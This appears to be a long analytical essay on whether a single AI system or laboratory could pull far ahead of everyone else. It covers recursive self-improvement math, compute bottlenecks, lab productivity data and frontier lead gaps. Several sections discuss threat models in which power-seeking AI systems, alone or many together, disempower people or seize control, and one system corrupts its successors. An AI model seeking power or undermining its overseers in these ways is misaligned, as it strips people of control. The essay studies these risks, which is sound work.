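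Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in the same discussion that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The author replies that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its enemies' weapons. By Kokotajlo's figures, a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace might equal fifty years of ordinary progress in military technology.

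These replies may be right, but a country that has to disable Russia's nuclear weapons is not winning by growth alone. It must take an enormous military risk, and Russia would have a reason to act early, while its weapons still worked.

Tomasik thinks a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might show the same restraint as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly after 1945. He adds that such a country might not need to attack anyone, because AI would allow far more surveillance and control than any government had in the 1940s, or because its economy might outcompete all others.

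The decision not to drop bombs is therefore weak evidence of whether a country would let itself outgrow the world. American economic policy after the war is more relevant. Through the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe billions of dollars to rebuild industries that would compete with its own, while it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The United States seems to have acted more like a member of Forethought's alliance, which excludes its adversaries, than like a country trying to leave everyone behind.

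### A community of machines

Hall advised a lone AI to join the human economy, but he also expected AI systems to form an economy of their own. Sotala quotes a scenario from "Engineering Utopia" in which a community of AIs grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years. The community doubles every seven months, twice as fast as Hall expected a lone AI to grow if it bought its hardware on the market.

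For much of the decade, the community would look fairly small. At a constant growth rate, it would be equivalent to about 12 million people after five years, roughly the population of Belgium, and to 450 million after eight. Most of the growth would come in the last two years.

Hall did not think distributed growth was safe. He expected ideas to spread so quickly among networked AIs that a "cultural revolution" could sweep the whole community in minutes, much too fast for people to supervise. He wanted researchers to learn how ideas evolve in such communities and how to curb the excesses.

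In what Sotala calls a collective takeoff, a community of AIs begins by trading with people, who own the factories and know how to run them. As the community grows, the AIs trade more with one another because people are too slow to be worth dealing with. People can then lose their place in the economy even if no single AI outgrows the others.

How long people kept that place would depend on what they could still sell. Vinding thinks a machine would need people for a long time because they have an enormous amount of unwritten practical knowledge, such as which knobs to turn on an oil rig. Sotala replies that companies have a strong incentive to reorganise work so that machines can learn it. For example, after an AI system from DeepMind improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15%, DeepMind suggested adding sensors so that the system could improve it further.

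A commenter on Sotala's post points out that slow factories and transport rule out a takeoff in minutes or days and might stretch it over decades. A slower takeoff would give people more time to prepare, but not anything new to sell at the end.

Tomasik expects that people will eventually have to hand power to faster minds, either trusted AI systems or digital copies of human brains. Several such systems might keep a balance of power for a while, but he thinks that in the long run one will probably win or they will agree to merge. His reason is that a machine ruler, unlike a human king, could reprogram its servants to want to obey. If he is right, distributed growth may only delay a singleton.

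### Many systems instead of one

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that the danger is nearly all people permanently losing power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He rejects the assumption, made by many writers on AI risk, that people can lose control only to a single dominant machine. Chimpanzees are at the mercy of human beings even though no single person or government rules the world.

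Carlsmith considers a world in which almost all of the most capable AI systems seek power in ways their designers didn't intend and also drive most scientific and economic growth. People's position would then be precarious, even if the systems competed with one another and none was far ahead. He doesn't think this situation requires a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion.

He uses another story about chimpanzees to explain how such systems might gain influence. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and plan election campaigns in exchange for food and entertainment. They would help people mainly for the rewards, and some would take power if they saw a chance. But a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it. More and more people would therefore rely on the chimpanzees,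 and each new use would give the animals another opportunity to take power.

The comparison with ordinary chimpanzees has limits, some of which Carlsmith points out. Chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can train and test their machines. People will also have trustworthy AI tools to help them resist, and the power-seeking systems may interfere with one another. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Both estimates include catastrophes caused by a single system as well as those caused by many.

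Rivalry between machines would protect people only if at least one side needed people or cared about them. Otherwise, the machines could fight for years over the places where people live without either side defending them.

### Losing without a fight

Carlsmith's machines try to gain power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose it without any machine trying to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without people.

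In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of total spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and consider what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

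If machines do the work, companies pay less in wages and people have less to spend. Governments then collect their taxes from AI companies and depend less on everyone else. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that waits for a person to approve each decision will tend to lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from the change will also use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

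Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. People are relatively disempowered because their share of all income falls from 100% to 2%, so their wishes have little effect on what the economy produces. If machines also compete for land and energy and push up the prices of both tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of either as before. They may then struggle to meet their basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment.

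In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse, as they do in Hanson's model. The collapse comes before machines can do every job. Rising wages early in automation would therefore not show that people were safe.

### Owners, voters and obedient machines

The simplest reply is that people own the machines. In the example above, 98% of income no longer goes to people. But it must go to somebody, and the law doesn't let machines own property. If people own all the machines, they receive everything the machines earn.

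Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people well off, but they doubt that these would keep people in control. For example, a million people could own an investment fund in which an AI makes every decision. The AI would reinvest almost all the profits in more computers, because any fund that paid out more would fall behind. The owners would become enormously rich on paper but never get to decide what the economy is for. Ownership is also unequal, and someone who owns nothing has only their labour to sell.

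Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and the state may have less reason to do so once it no longer needs its citizens' work. Oil-rich countries give some idea of what might happen. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, with a huge fund that invests the proceeds for the public. Saudi Arabia has no personal income tax and no national elections. Citizens can evidently keep their influence over a state that has another source of money, but having strong institutions beforehand seems to help. But even the Saudi government needs human soldiers and officials, so it is an imperfect guide to a government that needs neither.

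Another reply is that machines might faithfully serve their owners. A thousand AIs that trade too quickly for people to follow would then be acting as agents for a thousand people. Those people would be left out of the negotiations in Sotala's machine economy, but they would still receive the proceeds.

This is a good answer to Carlsmith, whose argument depends on machines that seek power against their designers' wishes, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues. If every employer tells an AI to cut the wage bill and every AI obeys, the employers may impoverish their own customers. They could tell the same AIs to help negotiate an agreement, but some employers would probably do better by staying out of the agreement.

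People might also organise to stop the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one because hardly anyone in them opposes the slide into catastrophe. He argues that the feedback in both scenarios makes things steadily worse, whereas real people would get frightened, protest and push governments to act.

Jedlička also stresses that expectations can have effects of their own. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that powerful AI is coming could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

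He is right that a slide without serious resistance would be unusual. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice, but they think rich companies would weaken the response. Strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers, so people will have the most leverage before machines replace them. But they may not feel much need to use it then, especially if wages are still rising.

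### On the winning side

Suppose that a single machine has 1 unit of capability and the rest of the world has 1,000. In one case, people direct 900 of those units. In another, they direct only 10, and the other 990 belong to a machine economy that operates with little regard for people. The critics are right in both cases that the single machine is far behind "humans and machines together". But in the second case humans have still lost, because machines they don't direct hold almost all of the capability.

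When one machine tries to outgrow everyone, Hall's community of AIs is part of the rest of the world and helps make that machine's task hopeless. But the community itself could also leave people behind.

We can't tell which of the two worlds people live in by counting the units they own, because owners may have no practical choice about how to use them. The 990 units are still theirs in a meaningful sense if they can overrule their machines and bear the losses, but not if anyone who does so soon loses everything to a competitor who doesn't.

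## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up inside one laboratory

AI that improves AI is the most likely way for one machine to grow much faster than everyone else. This requires a feedback loop strong enough that improvements keep coming faster, and the gains have to stay inside the laboratory that made them. Otherwise the leading system grows at roughly the pace of its rivals, either because the loop is weak or because its results spread quickly and speed up everyone.

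### The returns to research

Researchers describe the strength of the loop with a number called the returns to research, written *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total effort put into improving it. Software is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to reach the same ability.

Suppose that a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers and that AI systems do all its research. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling is harder, though. If *r* is 1.2, it takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much work as the last one. Twice as many researchers get through 1.78 times as much work in 89% of the time, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold and each doubling takes 35% longer. In general, each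 doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
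| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

An *r* just above 1 speeds up growth only modestly. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take three years instead of five. Growth looks like the sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind only when *r* is well above 1.

The calculation simplifies an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains how researchers have applied it to AI:

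d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of computers, AI labour grows in proportion to *A*. Growth then accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. The table assumes that *λ* is 1. At a given *r*, a lower *λ* would make both acceleration and slowdown more gradual.

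Ord points out that this equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers. AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound.

A feedback loop that fizzles out can still produce a large gain first. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models an initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. If software had been doubling every eight months and automation cut this to two, the next five doublings would all come faster than before, even with *r* at 0.7. The laboratory would make a 32-fold gain in about twenty months instead of forty before its progress fell below the old pace.

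### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can't observe *r* directly, so they estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both at about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 1, on the dividing line. The lead author works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

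There is less dispute about how fast research effort is growing. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of software progress vary far more, partly because some cover only pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and others cover every stage. The table shows the *r* that each estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues implies if research effort triples every year.

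| Estimate of yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a more recent estimate) | 2.1 |

The estimates range from a loop that dies away quickly to one that explodes. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from the historical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. That is a reasonable reading of the higher estimates, but the lower ones don't support it.

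### Whether experiments run short of computing power

Laboratories have always hired researchers and bought computers at the same time, so their history offers little evidence about what happens when only the number of researchers grows. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and nearly all the rest went on experiments. Without more chips, a million extra researchers would soon have to wait to run their experiments.

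Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Ho and Whitfill find that this split cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. If its stock of computers stayed fixed, a laboratory with an *r* of 1 would take 59% longer for each doubling than for the last, and it would need an *r* of 3 to keep a steady pace.

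Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this bottleneck. For example, more efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the computing power needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the bottleneck would disappear.

This reply works only if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will happen in the largest models. There is some evidence that they can't. Algorithmic progress seems to have been faster at large scales than at small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only in big training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if the laboratory stopped adding computers, its models would eventually stop improving, however clever its researchers were. But Cunningham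 and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they knew they would soon have more computers, and might have found different ones if they had expected no more.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, with inconclusive results. Ho and Whitfill want better experiments, including some that give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Until somebody runs them, the estimates of *r* above apply to a world in which laboratories keep getting new chips.

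### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by using far more labour and money. Thorstad accepts that AI systems could hold more knowledge than people can, but he thinks the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

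Falling productivity alone doesn't stop the loop, because *r* already accounts for it. At an *r* of 1.2, every doubling takes 78% more work than the last but still comes sooner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also distinguishes the work an improvement takes from the time it takes. Progress can speed up while improvements get harder, as long as the amount of work people and machines can do grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

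Moore's law is an awkward example for Thorstad. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold rise in effort is only a little over four doublings, so *r* for chips was about 5. If the workforce that designed the chips had grown as fast as the chips improved, progress would have accelerated sharply. It couldn't grow that fast because making chips faster did not add engineers. With automated AI research, faster chips would come much closer to doing so. A long record of falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, although *r* for AI software need not be 5.

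Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and similarly modest gains in weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

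Ord shows that part of this argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The loop depends on whether a better system does more AI research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

Thorstad's most persuasive point is that fast growth would have to last a long time. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the idea of an explosion partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the accelerating growth of its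 time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Even a reliable estimate of *r* today would not show that *r* will stay at that value for ten more doublings.

### How short a cycle can get

According to Thorstad, in one of Bostrom's models intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. All growth beyond the first thousandfold would take about three days. Such models treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory works in cycles. It develops an idea, trains an AI system with it, and then uses that system to look for the next idea.

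Ord calls the length of a cycle the "generation time" and shows that growth can't become infinite at any particular date unless this time shrinks towards zero. His simplest case assumes that each generation of computers takes half as long to develop as the last. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, growth settles at a steady rate, which would be 16-fold a year with one doubling per generation.

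A cycle can take seconds when an AI agent rewrites the program that directs its own work, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking equipment could take decades. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems could keep making their own training faster. Ord agrees that this would shorten the cycle, though he expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. The eight-day doubling in the table above would be hard to achieve with any method that requires a full training run.

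Ord therefore thinks it most likely that growth will speed up as machines replace people, then become fast but steady exponential growth, and finally plateau. This would not necessarily be safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year.

### What the laboratories measure

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their research their own systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, states that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also states that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

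An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic accepts that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code and now do that part eight times as fast, they finish their work about 1.8 times as fast. The share of merged code also doesn't show who chose what to build.

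Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a piece of AI training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results are impressive, but AI should do best on this kind of problem, because a computer can immediately check whether the code has become faster.

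Choosing what to work on is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision about 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This lead over people is much smaller than the coding figures suggest.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it may still be fairly small. But computing power is scarce at a laboratory, and OpenAI would hardly take so much more of it away from experiments unless the AI coders were useful.

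Most estimates of the overall effect on productivity come from asking people. Anthropic's staff reported in the documentation for Mythos Preview that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People can be badly wrong about this. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

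Test results in recent system cards (the technical reports that developers publish with new models) are also mixed. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when obstacles will start to slow it.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that successes like these will add up to a self-sustaining process. Google's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model, but people chose the goal. He compares this to the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measurable target could have led a machine from Newton's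 mechanics to general relativity.

Klainerman may be right that current systems can't invent a new scientific framework, but they may not need one to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains in AI efficiency to many small changes, and a minority to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A machine that could find only small changes might still keep improving AI for some time, though Klainerman's objection would matter more once those changes ran out.

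### A loop below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of a model's software raises its score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double the laboratory's research effort. That threshold is about 15% more effort for each point.

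The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI had made engineers four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to keep accelerating without more people or computers, but appear to be getting stronger.

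The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If people account for a third of research effort and computers for the rest, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total effort by only 60%, or about 3% per point. But the highest estimate of software progress gives an *r* of 2.1, which lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points have probably added more than the first.

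In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their estimate a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also find that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. Favaro and Clark reserve it for systems that improve themselves without people. Some of the disagreement about whether the process has begun is therefore only about what the term means.

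A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the step needed no computing power, the process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

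They also think AI could improve faster and faster at narrow tasks but not at everything else. Progress might be very fast in programming and mathematics, where machines can check their own answers, and slow in work that depends on data nobody has collected. A system like that could be far ahead in AI research and still be a long way from overtaking the rest of the world, which also runs hospitals and builds power stations.

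### Whether the gains stay inside

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that can run through a whole research operation, with AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. Most of such an operation could fit inside one company, and if the company improved only its software, it could keep the results secret.

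The economic version of the loop is harder to keep inside one laboratory. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual firms. But it works only if customers can use the AI, and the chipmakers also sell to the firm's competitors. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that laboratories have strong reasons to get their systems adopted throughout the economy. If experiments run short of computing power, a laboratory can't rely on the secret loop for long and has to return to the economic one, which involves everyone else.

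A chain of AI systems, each improving on the last, might not count as a single machine either. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib argues that an AI would have the same reason as people to hesitate before building something more capable than itself, because it couldn't be sure that its successor would share its goals, and a successor with different goals would be a competitor. Ord worries about the opposite case, in which one system with harmful goals deliberately corrupts every system that comes after it, so that they would all count as the same machine.

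Several organisations are trying to build the loop at the same time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes efforts at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and start-ups, although people still choose the research goals and check the results. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. Researchers also spread knowledge between laboratories when they change jobs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving with several other researchers to found Discovery Loop, which will first use its automated research system to improve its own AI designs. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, has moved to OpenAI to lead its work on self-improvement.

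The number of competitors supports Hall and Hanson only if the competitors stay roughly level, and that depends partly on *r*. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. When the leader finishes the tenth doubling in the first table, its software is only 4% more efficient than the rival's if *r* is 0.7, but twice as efficient if *r* is 1, about six times if *r* is 1.2, and more than 100 times if *r* is 2. The advantage from a six-month lead shrinks over time if *r* is below 1, because both laboratories slow down, and grows if *r* is above 1.

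An advantage in computing power works a little differently, because a laboratory with 10% more computers than an otherwise equal rival can run 10% more AI researchers from the start. By the time the rival has finished ten doublings, the larger laboratory's software is 24% more efficient than the rival's if *r* is 0.7, twice as efficient if *r* is 1, and more than four times as efficient if *r* is 1.2. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop is still below the threshold, a small advantage in chips should level off instead of compounding. But they also warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power, and the same would apply to differences in chips.

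## How far ahead the leading system is

Hall and Hanson expected rivals to stay close behind any leader, while Yudkowsky expected the leader to pull far ahead once capability grew fast enough. Nobody could measure the gap when they made their arguments. Several organisations now measure it regularly, and they find that the leader's closest rival is usually weeks or a few months behind and the best Chinese models are about half a year behind. But outsiders can measure only the models that developers let them use.

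### Changes at the top

The best record of who leads comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the research loop. Epoch AI calculates the index from more than 50 tests of language models. It estimates each test's difficulty from the results of all the models that took it, and a good result on a harder test counts for more. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time.

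GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the leading model for 352 days, and no model since has led for even 100. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this turnover as a sign of much fiercer competition.

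A company can stay in the lead much longer than any one of its models. OpenAI often overtook itself, so "changing hands" is a little misleading. By Epoch's dates, an OpenAI model was at the top from September 2024 to November 2025, except for about three weeks in the spring of 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led. GPT-5 led for only 61 days before OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 Pro, but it took 103 days for another company to match GPT-5, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

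Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a new leader, even if the rise is well within the margin of error. Some of the 17 changes in the lead may therefore not be real, although models with scores that close are presumably about equally capable. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released less than seven weeks later, scored 161.0, and either score could be off by several points.

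More recently, different systems have led on different tests. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Developers choose which results to announce, so Astra's higher score doesn't show that it was better overall, but the two results suggest that neither company was far ahead.

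### Models that anyone can download

The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with enough computers can run it. These models show how quickly abilities developed at one company reach everybody else. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with the most recent leader it had caught up with. On average, it was four months behind. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a three-month lag for 2023 to October 2025.

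The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required the model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the lag would have been six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months.

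The lag is similar on cyber-attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

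Models that trail the leader can also be cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which did equally well on that test. For the same money, the rest of the world could run nearly twice as many copies of GLM-5.2 as of Opus 4.5.

All these lags give the age of the best model that followers have already matched. The leader's current lead is the time followers will need to match its newest model, which equals the lag only if progress is steady. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

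A later test suggests this may take them a while. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it failed at the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

### American and Chinese laboratories

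Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones seem to differ widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper. Other estimates are in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind.

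Who is keeping up is better measured in months than in percentages, because a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a lag of half a year. In June 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2, only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. But an American model had already passed 153.2 the previous November, seven months earlier. The percentage also depends on the scale. Tom's Hardware reports that on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a difference of 28%.

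Tom's Hardware also reports that the lag may grow to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories have made it harder for others to train on their models' answers. If the lag grows, it will be partly because governments and companies chose to widen it.

The leader's nearest rival has usually been another American company, so the gap between those two matters more than the Chinese lag in judging whether one machine is far ahead of all the others. The Chinese lag would matter much more if the American government merged the country's leading laboratories or took control of them, because the nearest rival would then be Chinese and about half a year behind instead of a few weeks.

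Leads also shrink when the leader slows down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

### How advances spread

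Followers don't have to repeat all the leader's work. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't follow them. The estimate is rough, since nobody can observe a Chinese AI industry that never learned from the American one. If it is about right, a leader that could keep all its work to itself would be about twice as far ahead.

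Advances spread partly through publication. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and other companies built their language models on it. The leading companies now publish much less about their best systems, but ChinaTalk notes that researchers still learn about promising techniques from blog posts, and that ideas spread through house parties in San Francisco. Open-weight developers publish the models themselves, so any laboratory can examine and adapt them.

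Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, because they can spend money on it with less fear of a dead end. OpenAI helped its rivals in this way in September 2024, when it announced o1-preview, an early version of o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the first capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months later, although it was not a complete match. Open-weight models had needed more than a year to catch up with GPT-4. Knowing what was possible can't explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek also had strong researchers and a good model to start from.

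Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Lilian Weng did when she moved to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees did the same when they founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus later ended GPT-4's long lead. Nobody has measured how much such moves shorten the gaps. They probably spread more knowledge among companies in San Francisco than between California and Beijing.

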